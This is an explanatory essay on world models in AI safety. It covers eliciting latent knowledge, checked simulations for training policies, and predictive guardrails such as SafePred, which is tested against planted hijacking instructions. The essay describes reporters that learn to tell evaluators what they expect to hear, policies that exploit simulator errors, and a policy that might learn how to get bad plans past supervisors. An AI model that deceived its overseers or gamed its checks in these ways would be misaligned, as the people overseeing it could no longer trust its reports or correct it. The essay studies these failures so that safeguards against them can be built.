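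Ruthenis is also unsure whether the model would be inert, meaning that it would not act on the world. Building a model this powerful would take very strong optimisation, which is dangerous in itself, and the process that builds it might develop goals. Intuitively, though, it should be possible to produce a model with no policy on top. Ruthenis is "cautiously optimistic" but says this problem could be a reason to give up the plan.

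### Objections to the plan

Some readers of the proposal think that a good world model needs an agent to build it. They argue that only something with goals can decide which facts are worth learning, since even wrinkles in shirts offer endless facts to learn. Ruthenis answers that people can make that choice by selecting the data, and can later design an invention themselves by combining the model's concepts. This works if people know roughly what they are looking for.

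Another objection is that a model that predicts people well must represent them in some detail, and a simulated person or AI might realise that it is in a simulation and try to influence whoever reads the output. Ruthenis suggests training only on physics or biology, and expects a good model to summarise agents instead of simulating them in full. The critic replied that human choices have shaped almost all the data we have, so removing every trace of agents could make the model unreliable. Neither side has evidence, but the reply seems to narrow the plan, because a model of biology alone could not predict where warehouse workers will walk.

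Shane Legg proved that powerful predictors must be complex. Ruthenis grants this but points out that Wikipedia is also far too complex for anyone to hold in mind, and people use it easily because they read one page at a time. Legg's theorem is about a program's total length, so it doesn't rule out a long program that divides into readable parts. But the Wikipedia comparison doesn't show that the shortest program would divide that way.

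The same world can also be divided into categories in many ways. An earlier essay, *World-Model Interpretability Is All We Need*, notes that people can be grouped by country, by profession or by political movement. Each grouping is useful, and none can be recovered from the others. A commenter concluded that a model may contain several rough matches for a human concept, or none, depending on how it was trained. For instance, a warehouse model that sorts trips by delivery time might have no concept of a near miss.

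The essay's author conceded that "human values" may be too muddled to find in a model, but expected clearer concepts to be there, and said the natural abstraction hypothesis would be false if they weren't. That reply restates the assumption. The assumption is plausible for ordinary objects such as chairs and forklifts, but much less so for concepts people argue about, and safety depends on several of those.

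Requiring a world model to be readable may also take too much computation. If the model consists of ordinary prose, each query requires a full run of a language model, while a specialised network might need a thousandth of the computation. A detailed model of a city in plain English would be far too long for anyone to read. PlaySmith shows that a readable model can instead save computation, since its program ran much faster than the language model, but its worlds were tiny.

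Ruthenis argues that readability adds only a fixed overhead, because a program in any general-purpose language can be translated into any other by adding an interpreter of constant size. This is true of the program's length, but it does not limit how long it takes to run or find the program.

### Getting honest answers from a model nobody can read

If the model can't be made readable, engineers could train a reporter, a network that answers questions about what the model represents. In 2021, Christiano, Cotra and Xu named the problem with this approach "eliciting latent knowledge".

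Suppose the warehouse robot has a laser scanner that can detect a worker behind a stack of boxes, but the people training the reporter have only a camera. They ask the reporter whether anyone is in the aisle and grade its answers by looking at the camera image. The reporter could learn to be what Christiano and colleagues call a direct translator, which reports what the world model represents, or a human simulator, which reports what a person looking at the image would believe.

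On 1,000 questions about aisles in full view, the direct translator and the human simulator both get every answer right. Suppose that in 30 of the 1,000 training questions, a worker is hidden behind the boxes. The direct translator correctly answers "yes" to these and the human simulator answers "no", but the people marking the answers also wrongly expect "no". The human simulator then scores 1,000 and the direct translator 970, so training favours the human simulator even though it got those 30 questions wrong.

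Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) formalized this in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They call an answer truthful if it is correct, and honest if it is the most probable answer according to the AI's beliefs. They prove that if the evaluator makes mistakes the AI can learn to predict, every AI that performs optimally under the evaluator's feedback will simulate the evaluator.

An AI may learn to simulate its evaluator instead of answering honestly, even if the evaluator makes no mistakes during training. If the evaluator would err only in situations outside training, an honest AI and a simulator of the evaluator earn the same training reward. A training method that does not favour either may produce either one, so judging an AI only by its behaviour cannot guarantee that it is honest.

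The theorem shows that training may go wrong, but not how likely this is. In practice, training usually favours whatever a network learns most easily, but nobody knows which reporter that is. The direct translator could be harder to learn, because it has to match the model's internal concepts to human words, while a human simulator has to work out what people would conclude. Friedl and colleagues avoid the matching problem by assuming that the people and the AI share the same set of variables, so the practical problem may be worse than the one they analyse. However, their result does not rule out methods that look inside the network, and they suggest using interpretability tools to provide the feedback.

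*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) proposes a partial answer. During training, the model learns from evaluators of varying quality and is given a description of how good each one is. In use, it is given a description of the evaluator as ideal. If it has learned how answers change as oversight improves, it may extend the pattern and report the information it actually holds. However, training includes no ideal evaluator, so the method still relies on the model generalising in the right way.

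Decoders and text models have a version of this problem even without human marking, because they learn to match a record. A decoder trained on camera images learns to draw what the camera would show, so even if the latent state tracks a worker behind the boxes, a perfect decoded picture will show an empty aisle. A text model trained on incident reports predicts reports, so if staff report only half of all bumps, it will put the risk on the short route at 0.1 when the true figure is 0.2. A program can have an explicit variable for whether a worker is in the aisle, but if a detector trained on the same camera images sets that variable, it will be wrong about the hidden worker.

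## Using a separate world model to generate training data

Engineers can train a policy in a world model that nobody can read. They usually work in a loop, collecting real data, fitting the model to it, generating rollouts with the current policy, training the policy on those rollouts, and testing the result in the real environment. The test produces new data for the next version of the model.

Suppose the warehouse first sends the robot on 1,000 trips and chooses each route by coin toss. About 500 trips take the short route, and about 100 of those end in a bump. The estimated bump risk then has a standard error of √(0.2 × 0.8/500), or about 0.018. The policy can then practise on 100,000 simulated trips without hurting anyone, whereas the same number of real trips, still split by coin toss, would cause about 10,000 bumps. But the simulated trips add no information about the warehouse, so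 if the model's bump risk is wrong by 0.018, running more of them won't correct it.

### Dyna and Dreamer

Dyna, which Richard Sutton introduced around 1990, mixes real and generated data. After each real step, the agent learns from what happened, updates its model, and then learns from several steps generated by the model.

Mixing real data with the model's data dilutes the model's errors but doesn't remove them. Suppose the model predicts that the route through the loading bay always leads to a delivery, when the true probability is 0.2. If a fraction f of the training trips through the bay are real, the average delivery rate for those trips is 1 − 0.8f. This is below the short route's rate of 0.9 only if f is greater than 1/8, so with 10% real data the robot would still learn to use the bay.

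Dreamer, a series of agents that began in 2020, trains its policy only on rollouts generated by a world model, so real data affect the policy only through that model. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) trained the third version on Minecraft, where the agents still played the real game to keep their world models up to date. All of them found a diamond within 100 million steps of real play, without human recordings.

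*Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) describes Dreamer 4, an agent that learned to play Minecraft from 2,541 hours of recorded human play, without entering the game during training. The researchers first trained the world model on the recordings, then added a reward predictor and a policy that imitated the players. Finally, they froze the main network and improved the policy by reinforcement learning on rollouts generated by the world model. In 1,000 hour-long test episodes, the agent made an iron pickaxe 29% of the time and found a diamond 0.7% of the time. Experienced human players take about 20 minutes to find a diamond.

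The most informative comparison is with Dreamer 4's own policy before the last phase, which was trained by imitation on the same recordings with the same network. Training inside the world model then raised the policy's success rates and made it faster, with larger improvements for harder items. The survey *Reinforcement Learning* credits the more powerful model and the large, varied dataset, and notes that such a model is slower to sample from.

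Some language-model agents also use Dyna's approach. DynaWeb, one of the web agents in *Bridging the Agent-World Gap*, updates its policy and world model in the same loop and mixes imagined rollouts with a small share of real expert runs.

### Synthetic experience for language-model agents

When researchers report that generated data helped, they may mean that an agent trained on it beat one with no extra training, or that it beat one trained on the same amount of real data. The first result is much easier to get. Even the second doesn't show that the method needs less real data overall, because the world model needed real data too.

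In *From Word to World*, Li and colleagues fine-tuned copies of a 7-billion-parameter language model on 1,000 successful runs from either the real environment or a world model. The two sources worked equally well in ScienceWorld, and the generated runs were competitive in WebShop. In ScienceWorld, training on both sets together worked better than training on either alone, but that agent had twice as many examples, and no agent was trained on 2,000 real runs for comparison. The world models had themselves been trained on 40,000 real runs in ScienceWorld and 70,000 in WebShop. The results are therefore good evidence about the quality of the generated runs, but the experiment used far more real data than those runs replaced.

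In *Scaling Agent Learning via Experience Synthesis*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2025) went further and let agents learn by trial and error inside a world model. Their system, DreamGym, uses an 8-billion-parameter language model to predict the next page and whether the agent has completed the task. Before each prediction, the model writes out its reasoning, using the history, the task and similar steps from a store of past experience.

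DreamGym also generates new tasks by varying existing ones that are neither too easy nor too hard for the agent. If the agent succeeds with probability p, it rates the task by the variance p(1 − p), which is highest at p = 0.5.

The table shows average success for three language models. The reinforcement learning rows all use the same algorithm.

| Training | Real steps used to train the agent | WebShop | ALFWorld | WebArena-Lite |
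|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating recorded runs | 20,000 | 33.3% | 67.2% | 6.3% |
| Reinforcement learning in the real environment | 80,000 | 64.4% | 72.0% | 6.5% |
| Reinforcement learning in DreamGym | 0 | 63.8% | 66.5% | 11.7% |
| DreamGym, then the real environment | 5,000 | 72.5% | 74.4% | 11.6% |

The figure of zero excludes the recorded real steps used to train the world model. Fairly few of these can be enough, since agents passed 50% on WebShop with a world model trained on 10,000 steps.

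On WebShop, agents that practised in the world model did about as well as agents trained on 80,000 real steps. In ALFWorld, they scored 5.5 points lower than agents that practised in the real environment, and no better than agents that imitated recordings. On WebArena-Lite, a set of tasks on realistic websites, practice in the model nearly doubled the success rate, although agents still failed most tasks. Real practice was at a disadvantage there because the sites are slow to run and hard to reset.

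The new tasks account for part of the WebArena gain. Without them, one agent's success rate fell from 13.3% to 7.3%, and removing the written reasoning lowered it by the same amount.

The most encouraging result is in the last row: after practising in DreamGym, agents needed only 5,000 real steps to beat agents that had trained on 80,000. Finishing with real practice can also correct mistakes the agents learned from the world model.

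Agents that use software tools can practise on simulated ones. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* reports that in a system called Simia, reinforcement learning with simulated office tools worked better than with real ones, perhaps because the simulated tools responded more consistently. DeepAgent, which trained on simulated tool calls, beat a standard agent on two benchmarks, but this doesn't show how it would have done with the same amount of real practice.

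For terminals and code repositories, many projects build runnable environments instead of predicting what a computer would do. CLI-Gym takes a working system, breaks it with destructive commands and has the agent repair it. daVinci-Env built more than 45,000 environments from over 10,000 repositories, and the score on a test of fixing real software bugs rose roughly logarithmically with the number of environments. Commands actually run in these environments, which avoids the errors of a learned model, but engineers need software they can copy and run.

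### Robots

Training on generated data is even more useful for robots, because real practice is slow and can break things. DayDreamer, a 2022 version of Dreamer, trained a four-legged robot to stand up and walk in about an hour. The policy trained on sequences predicted by the world model while the robot kept collecting new data.

DreamGen, a 2025 system from NVIDIA, generates videos of a robot doing new tasks, infers the actions from the videos and trains a policy on both. With it, a humanoid robot learned 22 new behaviours, although its real demonstrations covered only one pick-and-place task. This is a gain over having no data on those behaviours, which is a weak baseline. DreamGen's video model takes an instruction as input instead of an action, so it isn't a world model in the narrow sense.

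Hafner and colleagues also trained Dreamer 4's world model on robot recordings. People could steer the imagined robot to pick up objects and flip a bowl, but the researchers did not report training a robot policy inside the model. Such training requires a policy to act on the model's own output. Yu and colleagues warn that many models look strong when they predict from real histories but get much worse under this condition.

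### Why the best-looking plan disappoints

In Ha and Schmidhuber's VizDoom experiment, the policy exploited the world model by moving in ways that kept the simulated monsters from forming fireballs. When the model had very little randomness, the policy survived for an average of 2,086 time steps inside the model but only 193 in the real game, slightly fewer than a player that moved at random. More randomness made this exploit unreliable, and a policy trained in the more random model survived for 918 steps in the model and 1,092 in the game.

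Exploitation does not require a model that is too optimistic on average. Suppose 100 plans are equally good, and the model's estimate of each plan's value has an independent, normally distributed error with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If Φ(x) is the chance that one error is below x, then the chance that all 100 are below x is

Φ(x)¹⁰⁰

This reaches one-half at x = 2.46, and the largest error averages 2.51, so the plan that looks best appears about 2.5 better than it is. This overestimate is 1.5 with 10 plans and 3.9 with 10,000. Training may compare far more policies, but similar policies tend to share errors and so count as fewer independent tries.

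When all the plans are equally good, the only harm is that the chosen plan turns out worse than predicted. If the plans' true values also vary, with a standard deviation of 1, the chosen plan looks 3.5 better than average and is really about 1.8 better, so searching still helps. If the errors are three times as large as the true differences, the chosen plan looks 7.9 better than average but is really only 0.8 better.

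The result can be much worse when the model is more accurate about some plans than others. Suppose there are 100 familiar plans worth 1 each, for which the model's estimates have typical errors of 0.1, and 100 unfamiliar plans worth nothing, for which the typical errors are 1. The best-looking familiar plan will appear to be worth about 1.25 and the best-looking unfamiliar one about 2.5. A planner that relies on these estimates will choose the unfamiliar plan and get nothing.

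Yu and colleagues say that improving a world model's average accuracy does not prevent catastrophic failures at the points a planner chooses. They recommend measuring how exploitable a model is, which recent papers on generative world models rarely do.

Some world models have errors that a policy could easily learn to exploit. Hafner and colleagues had a person try 16 Minecraft tasks inside several world models. The person completed 14 in Dreamer 4's model and 5 in the best earlier model. The earlier model tended to add large structures after the person placed a few blocks, so a policy trained in it could learn that a few blocks are enough to build a wall.

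Text models can also wrongly indicate that an agent has succeeded. In *From Word to World*, GPT-4o-mini completed every TextWorld task inside the world model, but the same actions succeeded in the real game only 69% of the time. The agent had not been trained in the world model, and training it there would reward it for finding more of these false successes.

### Defences, and what they cost in separation

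Most defences either keep the policy close to the existing data or collect new data on the situations the policy reaches. Both approaches make the policy and the world model less separate.

| Defence | Effect on separation |
|---|---|
| Short rollouts from recorded states | Practice stays near places that earlier policies visited |
| Several models, or an ensemble | None directly, but all the models depend on the same data |
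| A penalty for uncertainty | The new policy stays near actions in the data |
| A penalty for departing from an imitated policy | The new policy stays near the behaviour policy |
| Refreshing with new data | The model becomes most accurate for the current policy |

Short rollouts limit compounding error. In *When to Trust Your Model*, Janner and colleagues started rollouts from real states and ran them for only a few steps. This gives the policy less time to reach states where the model's predictions are unreliable, but a danger that takes 50 steps to develop will not appear in a five-step rollout.

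An ensemble is a group of models trained separately on the same task. If five models have independent errors with a standard deviation of 1, their average has a standard deviation of 0.45, and the overestimate for the best of 100 plans falls from 2.5 to 1.1. But models trained on the same records share many errors. In the dispatcher example, all five would put the bump risk at about 0.04 instead of 0.2, and their agreement would make the wrong estimate look reliable.

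Disagreement within an ensemble is still a useful warning that data are scarce, so engineers often subtract a multiple of it from the predicted reward. In the example with familiar and unfamiliar plans, subtracting twice the standard deviation lowers the best familiar plan from 1.25 to 1.05 and the best unfamiliar one from 2.5 to 0.5, so the planner correctly chooses the familiar plan. Subtracting it only once leaves 1.15 against 1.5, and the planner still wrongly chooses the unfamiliar plan. A very large penalty would stop the robot from trying anything new, including a safer route.

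Dreamer 4 penalises its policy for departing from the human play it learned to imitate. The researchers also trained the world model on ordinary stretches of play, leaving out the extra examples that ended in success. A model trained mostly on successes might predict success whatever the player did. Although the policy and the world model share a network, the part that predicts the world doesn't receive the task as input, so the task can affect its predictions only through the actions.

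Refreshing the world model corrects errors that the policy has learned to exploit. If the robot starts driving through the loading bay, the next set of records will include what really happens there, but someone has to run the flawed policy in the real bay to collect them. With web agents, the simulated pages become less realistic as the agent explores unfamiliar states. WebEvolver addresses this by retraining the world model along with the agent, and *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* reports that this let the agent keep improving after agents with a frozen world model had plateaued.

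### Practising danger without harm

Practice in a world model spares people and equipment. Chen and colleagues point out that even a web agent can do irreversible damage while learning, for instance by deleting an item on a real site. A model also lets engineers start every rollout just before a dangerous moment instead of waiting for one to occur. *Masked Diffusion Language Models are Strong and Steerable Text-Based World Models* lists this kind of control among the properties of an ideal world model.

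It is hard to make a world model accurate about rare dangers, because there is little data on them. If a robot has braked every time it met a forklift, the model has no data on what happens when the robot swerves instead, so simulated practice at swerving will only train the policy on the model's untested predictions.

Recordings of other people's accidents might help, even if nobody noted the exact actions. Hafner and colleagues tested something similar by training Dreamer 4's model with action labels for only the ordinary part of Minecraft, plus unlabelled video of two other regions, one of them full of lava. Its predictions of what actions would do in those regions got about 76% to 80% of the benefit of having all the labels, depending on the measure of image quality. This is promising, but a predicted image with only a small error could still be wrong about whether the player falls into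 the lava.

Engineers can write the rules by hand for hazards that are well understood. For example, a physics simulator can model a collision that nobody has recorded, as long as the engineers know the weights, speeds and braking distances.

### A new policy that knows only a checked model

A more ambitious safety proposal is to use AI systems to help build a readable world model, have people check the model, and then discard those systems. Engineers would then train a new policy on simulations from the checked model, without giving it access to real data.

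David Dalrymple (davidad) published an early draft of this plan in December 2022 as *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*. AI systems would write the model in a formal language, and people would review it much as programmers review code. The model would give ranges of probabilities where the facts are uncertain. The policy would be trained on "pessimized rollouts", which assume unfavourable values within those ranges.

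Suppose the model estimates a bump risk of 0.1 to 0.3 on the short route, and each bump reduces the reward by 0.4. At a risk of 0.2, the short route is worth 0.82, more than the long route's 0.8. At 0.3, it is worth only 0.78, so a policy trained on pessimized rollouts takes the long route. A verification program would then try to prove that the policy is safe under every model within the ranges.

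One reader of the draft pointed out that these ranges have to be wide enough to include a model that exposes any harmful policy, yet narrow enough for some useful policy to pass. The reader thought a toy example should be able to demonstrate this, and davidad agreed. Another objection, from the discussion of *Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment*, is that a good enough simulation of the world would very likely be harder to build than the Large Hadron Collider.

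Dalrymple later led Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme at ARIA, the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. In a call for applications, ARIA (2025) described the intended product as a "gatekeeper", made up of a formal world model, safety specifications and machine-learning components that propose policies. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the programme later moved away from its original machine-learning plans, and Nora Ammann took over from Dalrymple.

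Ammann explained in *Safeguarded AI* in May 2026 that £18 million intended for fine-tuning AI models had instead gone to tools for formal modelling and verification, because AI had advanced faster than expected. Ammann also thought timely international agreement on gatekeepers was less likely than before. The programme is therefore building tools that the proposal would need, but is no longer testing the proposal directly.

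### What the new policy would lack, and what it could still exploit

The new policy would learn nothing about what the model's builders left out. If the warehouse model contains only aisles, workers and forklifts, the policy won't learn how to respond to a wet floor or a shouted warning. Some critics think an AI that doesn't understand people, language or the economy would be too limited to matter.

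It would also have to connect "worker in aisle 3" with a camera image. Davidad's design assigns perception to other components, which estimate the state of the world or carry out short tasks. Those components would probably need real data, so the complete system would contain information that the checked model doesn't.

Some of this ignorance is deliberate, because a policy with no information about its supervisors would find it harder to deceive them. But if the world model describes how supervisors approve plans, the policy could learn how to get a bad plan approved.

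A policy can still exploit errors in a model that people have checked. Suppose the model has 10,000 rules, and each is correct with probability 0.999 after checking. We should expect about ten wrong rules, and the chance that every rule is correct is about 1 in 22,000. Training would then favour any policy that exploits the errors. Pessimized rollouts protect against an error only if the true value lies within the stated range.

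The policy could also learn a goal that matches the intended one only inside the model. Davidad replies that formal verification could rule out harmful behaviour whatever its cause. This is a strong answer to unintended goals whose effects appear within the model, but a proof covers only what the model represents, so it would not cover behaviour on wet floors if the model had no rule about them.

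The closest practical precedent is training robots in hand-written physics simulators. In 2018, OpenAI trained a policy entirely in simulation to turn a block between a robot hand's fingers, then ran it on a real hand. The engineers randomly varied properties such as friction and weight, so the policy had to work under many versions of the physics. This resembles davidad's ranges, but without any proof. The policy learned from scratch and people wrote the rules of its simulated world, but that world contained little more than a hand and a block.

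Experiments with richer worlds are further from the proposal in other ways. Dreamer 4's policy was first trained to imitate people, and DreamGym's agents were language models that already contained a lot of knowledge about the world. The game-playing programs of Lehrach and colleagues come closer, because people could read the code and it was the search's only source of information about the rules. But that code was checked by automatic tests, which can miss a rule, as they did with Aguilar Martín's tiebreak. None of these experiments trained a new policy in a checked model of a place where people live or work.

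## Using a separate world model for oversight

A supervisor can also use a world model without training anything inside it. Before the robot sets off, the supervisor can check the likely outcomes of its proposed route. Before the warehouse installs new software, engineers can test the new policy on thousands of simulated trips. With a mathematical model, a program can try to prove that the robot's plan keeps the risk of a bump below a stated limit.

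### What all three jobs need

Suppose the robot proposes action a in state s, and the supervisor allows it only if

P̂(harm | s, do(a)) ≤ L

where L is the highest acceptable risk.

This rule works only if the model represents the harm, and a model trained just to predict reward may not. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 163 works, describes this as the difference between task sufficiency and safety sufficiency.

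The model also has to be accurate about actions the policy rarely takes, because a check matters most when the robot does something unusual. A simulated test has to cover the situations a new policy reaches, and a proof has to cover every action the policy might take.

Finally, the model's errors should be independent of the policy's. A harmful action gets past the check only if the policy proposes it and the model misses the danger:

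P(harm gets through) = P(policy proposes a harmful action) × P(model misses it | policy proposes it)

Suppose 1 in 1,000 of the robot's proposals is harmful, and the model misses 5% of harmful actions in tests. If the model's errors are independent of the robot's, 1 action in 20,000 does harm. But suppose half the harmful proposals come from a flaw that the model shares, such as having no data on forklifts in the loading bay. The model then misses all of those and 5% of the rest, or 52.5% overall, so about 1 action in 1,900 does harm.

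As with an ensemble, separate weights do not make the errors independent. Wang and colleagues call this kind of shared error common-mode failure.

### Predicting consequences before an action

Much recent work on using a separate world model for oversight concerns computer-using agents, language models that operate a computer by clicking and typing. Some of their mistakes look harmless at first. *SafePred* (Chen, Liao et al., 2026) describes an agent that was setting up a Python project and tried to change the version of Python that the whole system relied on. The change would get the project running but break other programs, and repairing the damage could require reinstalling the system.

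SafePred puts a second language model between the agent and the computer. For each proposed action, this model receives the current screen, the task, the agent's plan, its recent steps and a list of safety rules. It predicts the next screen and the longer-term effect on the task, then lists any rules that the action would break. A formula turns the list into a risk score. If the score is above a threshold, SafePred blocks the action and sends an explanation to the agent, which revises its plan and tries again.

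Chen and colleagues tested it with a GPT-4o agent on OS-Harm, a set of office and system tasks, and on WASP, where web pages contain planted instructions meant to hijack the agent. They compared it with HarmonyGuard, which evaluates each action from the current state without predicting what follows.

| Test | No check | HarmonyGuard | SafePred |
|---|---|---|---|
| OS-Harm, followed the rules | 87.0% | 93.0% | 99.0% |
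| OS-Harm, completed the task | 22.0% | 24.0% | 35.0% |
| WASP, followed the rules | 54.8% | 92.9% | 97.6% |
| WASP, completed the task | 63.1% | 76.2% | 97.6% |

The evidence that SafePred catches delayed harm is weaker than it appears in the table. On OS-Harm tasks with long-term risks, compliance rose from 93.2% to 100%, which is consistent with a difference of three tasks out of 44. SafePred correctly labelled 90.6% of single actions in recorded WASP runs as safe or unsafe, compared with 89.5% for HarmonyGuard. Much of the benefit may come from the advice that follows a warning. Without the step-by-step advice, the agent still followed the rules on every long-term task but completed only 15.9% of them.

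### Why most alarms would be false

SafePred wrongly flagged 4.5% of safe actions. This sounds low, but harmful actions are rare in ordinary use. Suppose 1 action in 1,000 is harmful, and a check detects 95% of harmful actions and raises a false alarm on 2% of harmless ones. Over 100,000 actions, the expected numbers are:

| | Harmful actions | Harmless actions |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 95 | 1,998 |
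| No alarm | 5 | 97,902 |
| Total | 100 | 99,900 |

Only 95 of the 2,093 alarms, about 4.5%, are real. With SafePred's false-alarm rate and the same detection rate, about 2% would be real. The false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.1% for half the alarms to be real.

How much this matters depends on what happens after an alarm. If the agent proposes another action, a false alarm wastes a little computing time. If a person has to review every alarm, they will find nothing wrong in 21 of 22 reviews and may start approving actions without checking them.

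A second check on the flagged actions can reduce false alarms. If it has the same error rates as the first check and its errors are independent, about 90 harmful actions and 40 harmless ones stay flagged, so 69% of the actions still flagged are harmful. However, about 10 harmful actions get through instead of 5. A copy of the first check would not help, because it would flag all 2,093 actions again.

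Overall accuracy is a poor measure of how well such a check works. The check in the table is right 98.0% of the time, but a program that never raises an alarm is right 99.9% of the time. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports the same problem in real predictors. Several were fairly accurate overall but missed many of the risky actions, and they tended to miss more when predicting beyond the next action.

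### Do predictions make agents safer?

Zhao and colleagues also ran agents with and without predictions. Their two tests were HarnessAudit, a set of digital workflows with rules about access and private information, and IS-Bench, a set of household tasks for a simulated robot. Each agent worked either alone, with a predictor it could consult, or with a compulsory check that could block its actions. The table compares agents working alone with agents under the compulsory check.

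| Agent | Workflow safety score (0–100) | Workflow completion score (0–100) | Household tasks completed safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 → 85.1 | 83.6 → 82.4 | 23.0% → 22.4% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 69.5 → 72.2 | 88.1 → 88.2 | 20.4% → 33.0% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 → 74.5 | 85.7 → 77.3 | 28.3% → 21.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 72.5 → 78.3 | 89.8 → 85.2 | 27.5% → 26.0% |

The compulsory check made all four agents safer on the workflows, but only Gemini completed more household tasks safely. With the check, the models processed 6.3 times as much text on the workflows and 3.2 times as much on the household tasks. The optional predictor raised the workflow safety score for two agents and lowered it for the other two, which fits what Qian and colleagues saw when agents could choose whether to simulate.

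In these runs, the same language model acted and predicted, so it probably made many of the same errors in both roles. When Zhao and colleagues gave the Qwen agent a predictor from another model family, its safety score rose by 2.7 points with Gemini and 3.7 with DeepSeek, compared with 8.3 when Qwen checked itself. The predictors from other families therefore helped less than Qwen did, although nobody measured how independent their errors were of Qwen's.

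They then reversed the risk judgements in the Qwen agent's predictions, so that the check blocked what it had rated safe and allowed what it had rated risky. The safety score rose to 90.1, but the completion score fell to 13.7. An agent that can hardly do anything breaks few rules, so a safety score means little without the completion score.

In another test, they replaced the predictor with a sandbox, a copy of the environment in which they ran each proposed action to see what it did. The safety score was 84.7, about the same as with ordinary predictions. Predicting single steps more accurately would therefore probably not have prevented most of the remaining violations.

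A forecast can make an agent less careful. In one recorded run, the agent treated a forecast of zero risk as confirmation and published its work without checking further.

### Testing a policy before deployment

To test a robot policy in a video model, engineers supply a starting image and an instruction. The policy chooses the robot's movements, the model generates the next images, and the policy responds to them. A person or another AI system then judges whether the robot succeeded.

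Google DeepMind's robotics team did this with Veo, a video generator they had fine-tuned on robot recordings. In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025), they compared eight versions of a policy for a two-armed robot, using 80 combinations of scene and instruction. They checked their results, including those below, in more than 1,600 real trials. The simulated success rates were lower than the real ones, but they ranked the eight versions accurately.

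One measure of ranking errors is the mean maximum rank violation (MMRV). For each policy, we find the other policies that the model ranks in the wrong order relative to it, take the largest difference between its real success rate and theirs, and then average over all policies. Suppose three policies really succeed 90%, 60% and 50% of the time, and the model predicts 70%, 30% and 40%. The model puts the last two in the wrong order, so the violations are 0, 0.1 and 0.1, and the MMRV is 0.067.

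The Veo team also edited the starting images to add a new background, small or large distracting toys, or an unfamiliar object to pick up, and built matching scenes in the laboratory. For their best policy, the model ranked these changes by difficulty with an MMRV of 0.06. The correlation between predicted and real success was 0.86, but it was calculated from only a few data points.

*Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) reports even closer agreement. Its model predicted 540 sessions, 90 for each of six policies, and GPT-5 judged the generated videos. The predicted and real success rates had a correlation of 0.983 and an MMRV of 0.002. This test was easier, though, because the policies did not react to the generated images. The model received the first image and the policy's recorded actions, which can reveal how a session went. For example, if a robot misses a cup and reaches again,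 the recorded actions include two reaches. The coin game had the same problem, because the player's recorded answers revealed how the coin had landed.

Many world models overestimate how often robots succeed. *DreamTrue* (2026) found that baseline models often showed failed grasps as completed tasks. Its own model reduced the average error in success rates, measured against a conventional simulator, from 12.9 to 7.1 percentage points. In *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026), both models tested made tasks easier than they really were, although the comparison used only five real rollouts per task and policy. When *WorldGym* (2025) added random noise to a policy's actions, its model greatly overestimated how well the noisy versions would do but still ranked them correctly.

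*World Models Need Not Be Right to Rank Policies Right* (2026) explains how a wrong model can produce the right order. If the model's errors about two policies are b₁ and b₂, the predicted difference in value is

(V₁ + b₁) − (V₂ + b₂) = (V₁ − V₂) + (b₁ − b₂)

Simulation errors that are equal for two policies cancel when the policies are compared, even if the errors are large. The paper proposes using simulation to decide which policies to compare first, but eliminating a policy based only on real trials.

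Oversight often requires accurate risk estimates as well as a correct ranking. Suppose robot A bumps someone on 2% of trips and robot B on 1%, and the world model halves both figures. It correctly ranks B as safer. But if the warehouse allows bumps on at most 0.75% of trips, B would pass on the model's estimate of 0.5% even though its true rate is over the limit.

Two policies with the same success rate can also fail very differently. For instance, one might drop a parcel while the other hits a person. *GigaWorld-1* (2026) therefore includes the risk profile in what a simulated test should preserve. *WorldFailBench* (2026) tests whether a world model reproduces how a policy fails, at which stage of the task, and under what conditions it begins to fail.

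### Rare harms in simulation

The ranking results all concern common outcomes, so they can't validate a prediction about an injury that happens once in 1,000 trips. Even 1,600 real trials without an injury would only rule out injury rates above about 1 in 530, with 95% confidence.

Simulation is more useful for finding examples of rare harm. The Veo team had AI systems invent scenes in which the safe action depended on both the picture and the instruction. In one, a person's hand was close to a red block, and the simulated robot touched the hand when told "Quick, grab the red block!" In another, it closed a laptop with scissors inside. When the team staged these scenes with props, the real robot showed the same unsafe behaviour.

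This is strong evidence about those two behaviours, because a harm that engineers have reproduced is real even if the simulator is inaccurate on average. A search that finds no harm is much weaker evidence of safety, because the rollouts lasted only eight seconds, the model had trouble with small objects and contact, and objects sometimes appeared from nowhere.

### What world-model papers measure

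The survey by Yu and colleagues covers roughly forty papers on models for control, policy testing and synthetic data. It sorts their measurements into eight levels, from whether a video looks real to whether using the model improves decisions. The papers most often measure the model's error against recorded futures and the final success of a policy. Only about a dozen report whether the model ranks fixed policies correctly.

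Almost none of the papers report an exploitability gap, which is the difference between predicted and real value for a policy optimised against the model. This gap matters for oversight because developers will want their policies to pass tests in the simulator. Once they train a policy to do well there, a good score may partly reflect the policy exploiting the model's errors.

Wang and colleagues describe how different world model designs tend to fail. A compact latent state can represent a dangerous situation the same way as a safe one, object-based models can miss rare or hidden objects, and realistic video can hide incorrect physics.

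Zou (2026), in *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety*, points out that most models also omit the conditions under which their predictions hold. When visibility drops during a drive, for example, a safety engineer needs to know whether anyone has tested the car in those conditions.

### Proving that a plan is safe

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes systems built from a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The specification defines acceptable outcomes. The verifier checks a plan or policy against the specification and produces a proof that it complies, or an upper limit on the probability of a violation. The AI that wrote the plan can remain a black box. A proof can cover everything the world model allows, while tests cover only a sample of what could happen.

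They compare the change they want with the history of bridges. About 25% of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade. Better engineering theory later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade.

Suppose the warehouse's specification allows a bump probability of at most 0.02 per trip. The robot plans to take the short route only when its camera shows a clear aisle. According to the model, the aisle is busy half the time, driving into a busy aisle causes a bump with probability 0.4, and the camera mistakes a busy aisle for a clear one between 1% and 5% of the time. The verifier uses the worst value in that range, so the risk is at most

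0.5 × 0.05 × 0.4 = 0.01

and the plan passes.

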